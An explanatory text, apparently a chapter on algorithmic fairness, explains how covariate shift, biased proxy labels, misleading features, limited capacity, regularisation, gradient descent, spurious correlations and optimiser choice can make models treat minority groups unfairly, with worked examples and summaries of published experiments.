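Covariate shift means that p(x) differs between the training data and the population in use, while p(y | x) is the same in both. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied its effect on maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising the log loss. If the model can represent the true p(y | x) (it is "well specified"), a large enough sample leads to the right model even when the mix of people is wrong. If the model is misspecified, it can only approximate p(y | x), and maximum likelihood picks the approximation that fits best on average over the training mix, which may not be the best one for the population in use.

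Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of lecture slides, derives the result in a few lines. Only the divergence D in the log loss depends on the model, and its average across the whole population is

Σ p(x) × D(true probabilities at x ‖ model's output at x)

A well-specified model can bring every term to its minimum of zero at the same time, so the weights p(x) don't affect which model is best. A misspecified model can reduce some terms only by increasing others, and the best trade-off depends on p(x).

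Suppose the correct prediction is the square of a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Half of group A have the value 0 and half have 1, while half of group B have 1 and half have 2. The groups are equally large in the intended population, but group B makes up only 10% of the sample. The straight line that best fits this sample has an average squared error of 0.05 for group A and 0.91 for group B. If the sample had equal numbers from each group, the best line would have an error of 0.25 for each. A curve with a squared term fits everyone exactly in either case, as long as the sample includes all three values. If nobody in the sample had the value 2, infinitely many such curves would fit the other two values exactly.

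Importance weighting, the correction that Shimodaira studied, multiplies the loss on each example by the ratio of p(x) in use to p(x) in training. People with the value 2 are 5% of the sample and should be 25%, so each of them counts five times, and the best line under these weights treats both groups alike. The weighting also adds noise, because 5% of the examples now have 25% of the weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary maximum likelihood needs fewer examples than the weighted version when the model is well specified, and that no other method has a better error rate in the worst case.

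Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, found the same pattern in kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. Without weights, a misspecified model converges on the best approximation for the training population, which may be a poor one for the population in use. Greater capacity brings a model closer to being well specified, which is consistent with earlier findings that very large models perform better under covariate shift. The paper also cites an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a neural network early in training, but had less and less effect once the network had separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

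All of this assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of each label, whichever group they belong to. If that chance differs between groups and the features do not reveal the group, changing the mix of groups also changes p(y | x), as it did for the bank's shared score of 0.7. Giving the model more capacity does not help in this case.

Real samples are also finite, so a small group gets noisier estimates even from a well-specified model. Suppose that 40% of each group repay and the bank estimates the two rates separately, from 950 records for group A and 50 for group B. The typical error is 1.6 percentage points for group A and 6.9 for group B. With 20 times as many records, the error for group B falls to 1.5 points. This noise can make an estimate too high or too low, whereas false labels push it in the same direction every time.

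Unfairness is also harder to measure in small groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that in small groups defined by several attributes, such as race, gender and age together, standard measures often flag violations that are essentially noise. It proposes calculating the smallest gap an audit could detect in a group of a given size.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

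Label bias can occur even when every record is accurate. The outcome that matters is often missing from the data, so developers train the model on a proxy for it, and the proxy can misrepresent one group.

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the label it was meant to predict. The inputs came from a year of insurance claims and excluded race. The label was the patient's total medical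 costs in the following year.

The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Diagnosis counts may understate illness among people who see doctors less often, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

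Yet the algorithm predicted cost, its target, about equally well for both groups, so its scores were close to fair by the standard of calibration. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. The unfairness came from the link between cost and illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. A Black patient with the same expected cost as a white patient is therefore likely to be sicker, and a more accurate forecast of cost would not change this.

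All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, and to poorer relations between Black patients and the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors and found that those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

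A simulation estimated how many patients this affected by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

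| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The patients, features and training method were the same, so the differences must come from the label. The group chosen by predicted illness had nearly twice the share of Black patients as the group chosen by predicted cost, and still accounted for about three-quarters as much spending.

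Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing only the model's label, to one that combined health with cost, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

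### Why more features can make a proxy worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding a feature may not improve predictions when the label is a proxy, though developers often assume that more information helps. Among people who are alike in every other feature, the extra feature may be associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. They argue that developers should leave out such a feature. Their example is a model that predicts arrest as a proxy for criminal behaviour, with geography as the extra feature.

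The signs can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half the residents of each of two areas commit crimes, and the same people do so every year. Police arrest 50% of offenders a year in a heavily patrolled area and 10% in a lightly patrolled one, and never arrest anyone else. Among residents of the heavily patrolled area who were not arrested last year, 33% are offenders, and police will arrest 17% of the whole group next year. In the lightly patrolled area, 47% of the same group are offenders, but police will arrest only 5% of the group.

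A model that uses area as an input will rate residents of the heavily patrolled area as riskier, although fewer of them commit crimes. Without geography, the model would give all these people the same score, which is still imperfect but does not reverse the order. Geography improves the prediction of arrests, so a model that includes it would score better on held-out arrest records.

### Features that mean different things, or less, for one group

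A feature can also cause problems when the labels are accurate. In *Differential Expressiveness*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Shen (2024) uses the title term for a feature whose values have no consistent interpretation across people. One example is the number of Advanced Placement exams on a college application. American high-school students pay to take these exams after college-level courses. A wealthy student might register for an exam in every course, while a poorer student who took the same courses and did equally well might register for only one or two.

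Shen calls this the semantic form, in which the same recorded value corresponds to different values of a hidden quality, here academic achievement. In the distributional form, a feature's values differ between groups that ought to be similar. This form includes what Shen calls the existential case, in which the feature is missing more often for one group.

Anyone with the data can look for differences in distribution, but differences in meaning may not show up in it. Shen imagines one culture that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and another that steers them towards finance and economics. A firm that screens applicants by their economics coursework will overlook the best students from the first culture, even if students in both take the same amount of economics overall.

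With enough accurate labels, a model that knows the group can correct for a difference in meaning by learning what economics coursework indicates in each culture. It cannot make up for a feature that carries less information about one group, which is a separate fault from the one Shen defines. Suppose that half of each group would repay a loan, and that credit history correctly predicts whether an applicant would repay 90% of the time in group A but only 70% of the time in group B. The ideal scores are 0.9 and 0.1 in group A, and 0.7 and 0.3 in group B. A lender that requires a score of 0.8 approves 90% of the good payers in group A and none of those in group B. The scores are calibrated, the labels are correct, and a larger sample would not help. To approve good payers in group B, the lender needs a more informative feature or a lower threshold.

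### An experiment that compares the faults

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the strength of different faults by adding them to existing datasets in controlled amounts. They used five tables of records and two collections of medical images, and tested one of the tables with two groupings. On the tables they trained logistic regression, random forests (collections of decision trees) and support vector classifiers, which separate two classes by a boundary with a wide margin. On the images they trained two neural networks, DenseNet121 for chest X-rays and VGG16 for photographs of skin. No model had the protected attribute, such as race or gender, as an input, and none had a fairness term in its objective.

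The researchers created under-representation by deleting 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training and validation data. They created label bias by changing the same proportions of that group's positive labels to negative. They did not change the test data, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of positive cases that the model identifies in the advantaged group minus the same share in the disadvantaged group. They measured the strength of proxies by training another model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. That model's score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives their results for logistic regression and the two neural networks.

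| Dataset and positive outcome | Disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | Original gap | Gap with group deleted | Gap with 20% of labels flipped | Gap with all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime: low rate of violent crime | Communities classed as non-white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
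| NIH: disease on a chest X-ray | Women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin tumour | People with dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German: good credit risk | People aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas: no reoffending | Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables: employment | Non-white people | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

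Under-representation had surprisingly little effect. Deleting 80% of the disadvantaged group changed the gap by no more than 0.03 in any row. Deleting the whole group widened it significantly only for women in the Adult and X-ray data. For unmarried people the gap shrank, because the model identified 37% of their high earners instead of 29%. It probably predicted high incomes more readily because it was trained only on married people, 45% of whom had high incomes, compared with 7% of the unmarried people in the data.

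Covariate shift theory predicts a small effect if one rule suits both groups, because random deletion changes who is in the sample without changing anyone's label. But the experiment provides little evidence about groups that need very different rules, or about surveys that miss the poorest or sickest members of a group. The models also had no direct information about group membership, which limited what they could learn from more of the group's examples. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest that scarce, high-quality records from disadvantaged groups may be more useful for testing models than for training them.

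Label bias did much more damage. Flipping 20% of the positive labels changed the gap more than deleting 80% of the group in seven of the eight rows, though the change was statistically significant in only four. In the extreme case, where every positive label was flipped, the X-ray model's detection rate for women fell from 44% to 3%, while its rate for men rose from 46% to 52%.

The X-rays revealed a patient's sex almost perfectly, so the network could apply the false labels only to women. In general, the four rows with proxy strengths above 0.9 had the largest gaps when all the labels were flipped. Datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also varied proxy strength within the Adult and Folktables data by removing, one at a time, the features most correlated with the protected attribute. As the proxies weakened, label bias widened the gap less.

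A model can do a great deal of harm even when the gap between groups is small. In the Compas data, flipping all the positive labels of Black defendants barely changed the gap, from 0.17 to 0.15. But the share of non-reoffenders whom the model identified fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. Because the proxies for race were weak, the model could not confine the false labels to one group and predicted that nearly everyone would reoffend. The support vector classifier identified no non-reoffenders in either group, so its gap was zero.

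Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better for its members than including it. With 20% of the labels flipped, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight rows, by as much as 0.13. This evidence is weaker, because in five of those six rows the reduction was smaller than its standard deviation. In the sixth, for unmarried people, omitting the group reduced the gap by 0.07 even when no labels were flipped.

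The test data were random samples of the original records, so they kept any faults already in those records. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of an added fault, but not how much of an original gap, such as the 0.36 for unmarried people, came from biased data. Ceccon and colleagues propose a way to look for label bias without clean labels, by comparing how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group. Their measure rose with the share of flipped labels in almost every dataset, but barely moved for Compas. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that accurately record a difference between groups. In the example where credit history is less informative about group B, their measure would be 0.1 instead of zero, even though every label is correct.

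## How can a learning algorithm treat a group unfairly when the data are sound?

A learner can fail a group even if every label is correct and the sample matches the intended population. This happens when no rule the learner can represent works well for every group, or when its search favours rules that work well for the majority.

Suppose each person has one feature, x, which is either 1 or −1, and 90% of people belong to a majority and 10% to a minority. In the majority, the correct label is 1 when x = 1 and 0 when x = −1. In the minority, the labels are reversed. Half of each group has x = 1, so half of each group has the label 1. The records contain no errors, and anyone who knows a person's group and x can predict the label perfectly.

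Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With g = 1 for members of the minority and g = 0 for everyone else, its output is

q = σ(a + bx + cg), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The model has no interaction term, meaning one that multiplies x by g, so moving from x = −1 to x = 1 changes the total by 2b in both groups. At the lowest log loss, the slope with respect to each weight is zero. For a and c, this requires the average output in each group to equal the group's share of positive labels, which is one half, and that happens only if a and c are both zero. Everyone with x = 1 then gets the same score, p = σ(b), and everyone with x = −1 gets 1 − p. The condition for b is

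0.9(1 − p) − 0.1p = 0

which gives p = 0.9 and b = log 9, or about 2.2. With a cut-off of one half, the model labels everyone with x = 1 as positive. That is right for every member of the majority and wrong for every member of the minority.

| Rule | Majority correct | Minority correct | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without an interaction term | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Best linear rule | 100% | 50% | 95% |
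| Decision tree with two levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best linear rule (for example a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2) gives the whole minority a positive total, getting half of them right. No linear rule gets everyone right, because the total would have to rise with x in the majority and fall with x in the minority. Logistic regression can represent the best linear rule but does not arrive at it, because it minimises log loss rather than the number of errors. Raising c enough to label the whole minority positive, with b unchanged, would increase the average loss from 0.33 to 0.35. A decision tree that splits on group and then on x can get everyone right, and so can logistic regression with an interaction term.

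More records of the same kind would not change the result, since the calculation already uses the exact proportions. Balancing the groups doesn't help either. If they are equal in size, the condition for b becomes 0.5(1 − p) − 0.5p = 0, so p = 0.5 and b = 0. The two patterns cancel, and everyone gets a score of one half. In general p equals the majority's share, so even with a majority of 51%, the model would get every decision right for the majority and every decision wrong for the minority. No model, however flexible, could get everyone right without the group column.

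### Capacity, regularisation and rare outcomes

Too little capacity can also harm a group whose pattern is merely rare. Cunningham and Delany measured this with the underestimation score, which is the number of a group's members predicted positive divided by the number recorded positive. The score does not measure whether the individual predictions are correct. In the constructed case, the minority's score is exactly 1 even though every decision about the minority is wrong.

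Cunningham and Delany trained two gradient boosting models on the Adult census data, one with 5 small decision trees and the other with 50. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. In the data, 11% of women earn more than $50,000. The 5-tree model underfitted and predicted 6%, a score of about 0.55. The 50-tree model also underestimated women's incomes, but by less. The models' overall accuracies were 85% and 86%, so a developer comparing only accuracy would have had little warning of the underestimation.

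Regularisation and low capacity tend to pull predictions towards the overall average, which can change the labels given to one group but not another. Suppose that 24% of all people have high incomes, that women with a certain set of features have a 60% chance of one, and that men with another set have a 90% chance. If a heavily regularised model moves each score halfway to the average, the women's score falls from 0.60 to 0.42 and the men's from 0.90 to 0.57. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model still labels all of these men as high earners but none of the women, because the women's score was closer to the cut-off to begin with.

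Choosing the most accurate model can make this worse. Cunningham and Delany also predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using one decision tree with 30 end points and another with 1,349. The features predict reoffending poorly, so the large tree mostly fitted noise and the small one was more accurate on new cases. But the small tree also underestimated reoffending by white defendants more than the large tree did. Reoffending is the rarer outcome and an undesirable one, so this error favours white defendants. Underfitted classifiers associate rare behaviour too weakly with a minority, whereas psychologists have found that people associate it too strongly, an error called illusory correlation.

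To compare learners, Cunningham and Delany took two small datasets and added an artificial group that made up 15% of the positive cases and 30% of the negative ones. They trained seven kinds of classifier with mostly default settings. The three based on decision trees did not underestimate the group's positive outcomes. Nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a neural network all underestimated positive outcomes, and by more for the artificial group than overall. Since the data were the same, the difference must come from the learners, though Cunningham and Delany expected tuning to improve the weaker ones.

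They then increased the penalty on large weights in the neural network. When the artificial group made up 30% of both positive and negative cases, a strong penalty reduced positive predictions by about the same proportion for the group as for everyone. The group did worse than average only when it already had fewer positives in the data. In these experiments, regularisation only enlarged a difference that already existed.

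*Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* examines the causes separately, using simulated records of 5,000 university applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group with lower average test scores. Blanzeisky and Cunningham trained the same seven kinds of classifier and took the median of twenty runs. Adding random noise to the features increased underestimation, even though they had tuned every classifier on balanced accuracy, which weights accuracy on each outcome equally. They argue that noisy data force a developer to use a simpler model, since a complex one would fit the noise, and that the simpler model then misses the rare cases. Stronger regularisation increased underestimation in all four classifiers that allowed direct control of it. Underestimation was worst when positive outcomes were scarcest and the disadvantaged group was most under-represented.

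These studies do not show that the data were sound. Cunningham and Delany describe the Adult records as a clear case of negative legacy. A model with an underestimation score of 1 for both sexes would still predict high incomes for 11% of women and 30% of men.

Some forms of regularisation alter the training examples instead of penalising the weights, for instance by adding cropped or recoloured copies of each picture. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) describes earlier experiments by Balestriero and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which these techniques made performance depend on the class. Recolouring can affect classes differently because colour is an incidental detail of a car but helps to distinguish a lemon from a lime.

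### Why gradient descent learns the majority first

Even a model with enough capacity for everyone may learn about one group much later than another. Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split this average into two parts:

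L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

Here θ is all the model's weights, L₁ is the contribution of the majority's examples, and L₀ is the minority's. Both sums are divided by the total number of examples, so a small group contributes little to the slope that each step follows.

Bachoc and colleagues call a model that minimises L₁ alone a stereotypical predictor, because it ignores the minority, and one that minimises L a representative predictor. Under certain conditions, they proved that these come in pairs, and that the distance between the weights of each pair is at most

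4τ/δ

where τ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority's loss, and δ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority's loss near its flat points. The smaller the minority, or the less its examples vary, the closer the two predictors are. Bachoc and colleagues also proved that, except in small regions around the majority's own solutions, each small step of gradient descent on the total loss also reduces the majority's loss. The minority has no such guarantee.

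Their example has a single weight, θ. The majority's loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority's is 0.01(θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. The total loss is lowest at about 0.0099. If training starts at −2 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, the stereotypical predictor. It then takes about 228 more to cover 90% of the remaining distance to the minimum.

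In this example, finishing the training hardly helps the minority. Moving the weight from 0 to 0.0099 reduces the minority's loss by only 2%, because one weight cannot suit both groups and the majority counts for a hundred times as much. The logistic model in the constructed case has the same limitation, since it fails the minority even at the minimum of the loss. Longer training can help only if the model can learn the minority's pattern without giving up the majority's. A large network may be able to do this. Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, to distinguish cars from trucks after removing about 97% of the cars. The stereotypical and representative predictors differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the weights, but gradient descent took an average of 469 epochs, or passes through the data, to get from one to the other.

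An ordinary training run does not have to pass through the stereotypical predictor. The same network took about 100 epochs to reach 99% accuracy overall and 140 to reach 99% on the cars when it began from a random start. It took 600 epochs when the start was chosen to lead through the stereotypical predictor.

To measure the delay more generally, Bachoc and colleagues defined a catch-up cost. It is the number of additional epochs the minority's training accuracy takes to reach a threshold after overall training accuracy has reached it, divided by the number of epochs overall accuracy took. One set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept only some of the pictures in one class to make it the minority. The table gives the catch-up costs for a threshold of 90%. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small random batch of examples,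 and AdamW also adjusts the step size for each weight.

| Network | Number of weights | SGD, 1% of the class kept | SGD, 30% kept | AdamW, 1% kept | AdamW, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 166% | 326% | 214% |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 292% | 113% | 465% | 209% |
| ResNet50 | 25 million | 157% | 68% | 369% | 219% |
| ResNet101 | 42 million | 145% | 64% | 220% | 172% |

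When only 1% of the small class was kept, ResNet18 needed nearly four times as many epochs to learn that class as to reach 90% overall. With 80% kept, there was no delay under SGD. On the Adult data, Bachoc and colleagues treated high-earning women, who made up 3% of the training examples, as the minority. TabNet, a neural network for tables, had a catch-up delay of 416%.

The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. For ResNet18 under SGD, raising it from 90% to 99% reduced the figure from 292% to 61%. A network can quickly reach 90% overall accuracy without learning a class that makes up a thousandth of the data, but reaching 99% takes much longer for the majority too. Whatever the exact threshold, anyone who stops training when overall accuracy looks good may stop before the model has learned much about the minority.

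AdamW had a larger relative delay than SGD in most cases, partly because it often reached the overall threshold sooner. A fast optimiser can serve a minority better throughout training and still have a large relative delay. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, therefore studied how long each method takes to leave the initial phase, in which only the majority is sure to gain. Their bound on this time grows as 1/ψ² for plain gradient descent, where ψ is roughly the minority's share of the data multiplied by how sharply its loss varies. For sign descent, a simplified version of methods like AdamW, the bound grows as 1/ψ. If the minority's share of the data falls to a tenth, the first bound grows a hundredfold and the second tenfold.

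The difference arises because plain gradient descent takes small steps wherever the slope is small, as it often is for weights that matter only to a few examples. Sign descent ignores the size of the slope and moves every weight at the same speed. Lezane and colleagues point out that comparing upper bounds cannot show that sign descent is always faster, but their experiments suggest an advantage. In a dataset of forest types, aspen made up 1.6% of the examples and was hidden inside a larger class. Average accuracy on aspen during training was 64% with AdamW and 51% with SGD, compared with 91% and 88% for the majority. They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and tracked its loss on the rarest 5% of tokens (words and word fragments). This loss rose at first and then fell with AdamW, but rose throughout with SGD, while the loss on common tokens fell with both.

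### Do larger models help the minority?

Bachoc and colleagues advise developers to use larger networks and train them for longer. Their measurements of what it takes for a minority to catch up support this advice for training accuracy, but a model can also raise its training accuracy by memorising the group's examples. This seems to have happened in one of their experiments, which used the gradient boosting program XGBoost on the Adult data. As they added trees, training accuracy on high-earning women rose from 55% to 85%. Test accuracy on the same group rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stayed there, while overall test accuracy fell by one percentage point. In some of the image experiments, however, test accuracy on the minority also caught up.

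Large models may rely on spurious correlations, in which a feature often occurs with the label in the data but does not determine it. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in models large enough to fit every training example. One task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few blond people are men. Another was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most waterbirds appear against water. The labels are correct, but a model can do well on average by using gender or the background.

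Sagawa and colleagues gave each group equal total weight in the loss and then varied the size of the model. As they made the hair-colour network wider, its average test error fell, but its error for the worst-off group rose from 25.6% in the smallest network to more than 60% in networks that fitted the training data perfectly. On the bird task, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while every model that fitted the training data perfectly had one of at least 42.4%.

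Their explanation depends on how many examples a model must memorise. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, and the spurious feature points to the wrong label in 300 of them. A model that relies on this feature must memorise those 300 to fit the data perfectly. If the feature that determines the label is noisy, a model that relies on it might misclassify 20% of all examples and have to memorise 600. Both models can reach zero training error, so training error does not distinguish them. In the simplified linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, gradient descent approaches the rule with the smallest weights that still separates the classes by a fixed margin. Memorising an example requires extra weight, so gradient descent favours the spurious rule, which leaves fewer examples to memorise. A smaller model cannot memorise so many examples, so if it used the spurious rule it would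 misclassify much of the minority, and its training loss would be high because those examples are heavily weighted.

If the spurious feature were wrong half the time, relying on it would mean memorising 1,500 examples, and the model would learn the other rule instead. In simulations with balanced groups, larger models had lower worst-group errors than smaller ones. Giving the minority more weight in the loss does not have the same effect in a large model, because in the linear analysis gradient descent approaches the same rule with or without the weights.

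A model's preference for spurious features sometimes comes from the data rather than the learner. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in which relying on such a feature can reduce the loss on new examples from the same distribution. The model then fits the records better by using the feature, just as it does by copying biased labels. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a case where the preference comes from the learner. Another feature predicted the label perfectly, but ordinary training still produced a model that relied mainly on the spurious feature and overfitted the examples where it was wrong. The paper attributes this to the same preference for a wide margin between classes.

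The strength of a feature matters as well as how often it is right. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a linear model with one core feature of strength β_c and one spurious feature of strength β_s, which agrees with the label in a proportion α of examples. It gives this condition for the spurious feature to dominate:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

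The left side is the average influence of the spurious feature at the start of training, when the examples where it is wrong cancel some of those where it is right. With α = 0.9, the spurious feature dominates if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. Strength here means numerical scale, so a feature can dominate because its values are larger, even if it carries no more information.

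Sagawa and colleagues' finding about size applies to training with extra weight for the minority, so it does not directly contradict the advice from Bachoc and colleagues. Under ordinary training, they found high worst-group errors at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training more widely, with several families of image and language models. Making a model larger did not increase its worst-group error, and often reduced it if the model had been pre-trained on another, larger dataset. On the bird photographs, replacing a pre-trained ResNet18 with a ResNet152 cut the worst-group error by about 18%. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size.

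Together, these results favour larger pre-trained models when a developer has no information about groups and trains in the ordinary way. They give much less reason to expect that a larger model or longer training will help a minority when the model can learn about it only from a few examples. Helping that group means predicting accurately for new members, and the amount of extra size or training needed to catch up does not measure that accuracy.

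### Simplicity bias

In all of these experiments, either one group was small or a feature misled the model about some groups. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) asked whether a learner could favour one group without either problem. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, and often rely on the simple ones. This tendency, called simplicity bias, usually helps a model generalise. Bell and Sagun suspected that if one group's pattern was simpler, a model trained on both groups would perform better on that group at the other's expense.

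They built tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. ResNet-18 finds it easy to tell flowers from aquatic mammals and hard to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun joined an easy pair and a hard pair into one task with two labels, with the same number of pictures from each pair and each label. They compared the accuracy gap between the pairs in two situations:

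amplification factor = gap when trained together / gap when trained separately

The denominator accounts for one pair being inherently harder. A factor above 1 means training the groups together widens the gap. Across 30 such tasks, the factor was 1.19 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. The simpler models were inaccurate on everything, which may explain why they did not widen the gap. In the example Bell and Sagun describe in detail, ResNet-18 eventually classified all the training pictures in both groups correctly, but the gap on test pictures remained.

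The factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and later settled just above 1. Stopping early, a common form of regularisation, would therefore tend to increase the disparity, as it does for a small minority. Widening the network brought the factor close to 1. Sagawa and colleagues also found that larger models help when groups are balanced. Penalising large weights made almost no difference. Bell and Sagun had expected an effect, and suggest that it may depend on the model and dataset. Cunningham and Delany found that the same kind of penalty worsened underestimation, but they increased it until the model underfitted, and they measured the number of positive predictions instead of accuracy.

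They found similar disparities in two collections of real photographs. In FairFace, a collection of faces, they equalised the number of pictures and the distribution of ages across racial groups, then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age. The model was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled as Black. The gaps between this group and all but one of the others were larger than predicted from training on each group separately, while the gaps for white faces were smaller. With photographs of household objects from around the world, training on all income levels together widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and each of the other quarters. Here the researchers could balance the number of pictures but not the kinds of object, so differences in the data may explain part of the gap.

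It is hard to predict from the data alone which group a model will classify less accurately. Bell and Sagun compared ResNet-18's accuracy on the pairs of categories in CIFAR-100 with the distance between the two categories' average images. The distance explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The order of difficulty also changed from model to model, although some pairs were hard for most models. An audit that checks only whether a dataset is balanced would miss this kind of disparity.

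Simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer method that rescales each update to a matrix of weights so that it has the same strength in every direction. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate. The researchers then trained an image classifier on pictures of handwritten digits, adding to each picture a bright pixel whose position identified the digit. The model could therefore use the digit's shape, the pixel, or both.

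The SGD model relied on the digit's shape for much longer, while the Muon model began using the pixel early. When the researchers tested the models at the end of training on pictures in which the pixel and the shape conflicted, the SGD model mostly followed the shape and the Muon model mostly followed the pixel. The training data were identical, so the difference came from the optimiser. But when the researchers made the pixel bright enough, SGD learned it first and Muon did better on digits without a pixel. Removing simplicity bias therefore helps when the spurious feature is the stronger one and hurts when it is weaker. Lezane and colleagues found that Muon worked better than SGD for minorities in experiments where a group was rare, which is a different problem from a misleading feature.

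The effect can change with other training settings too. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that when Muon estimates its steps from small batches, the resulting noise makes it learn the strongest features first again. In tests of ordinary training on several datasets, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that the choice of optimiser affected accuracy and the gaps between groups more consistently than model size or batch size did. Each optimiser's effect varied between datasets, so a developer who wants to know which optimiser treats a particular group best has to train the model with several and compare the results.

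## When does a classifier exaggerate a bias in its data?

A classifier amplifies a bias when the difference between groups is larger in its outputs than in its data. For groups A and B and a favourable decision such as a loan,

amplification = (A's rate − B's rate in the outputs) − (A's rate − B's rate in the data)

The bank's model widened the recorded gap between men and women from 20 percentage points to 30, so its amplification is 10 points. A negative value means the model narrowed the gap, and zero means it copied the gap, however large it was.

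Some amplification comes from the learner, but even a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly can amplify a bias when it turns them into decisions.

### How a cut-off widens or closes a gap

Suppose a model's only input is a person's group, the two groups are equal in size, and the records list 60% of group A and 40% of group B as creditworthy. The model with the lowest log loss gives everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.4, exactly the rates in the records. If a bank approves applicants who score above 0.5, it approves everyone in A and nobody in B. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100, an amplification of 80 points.

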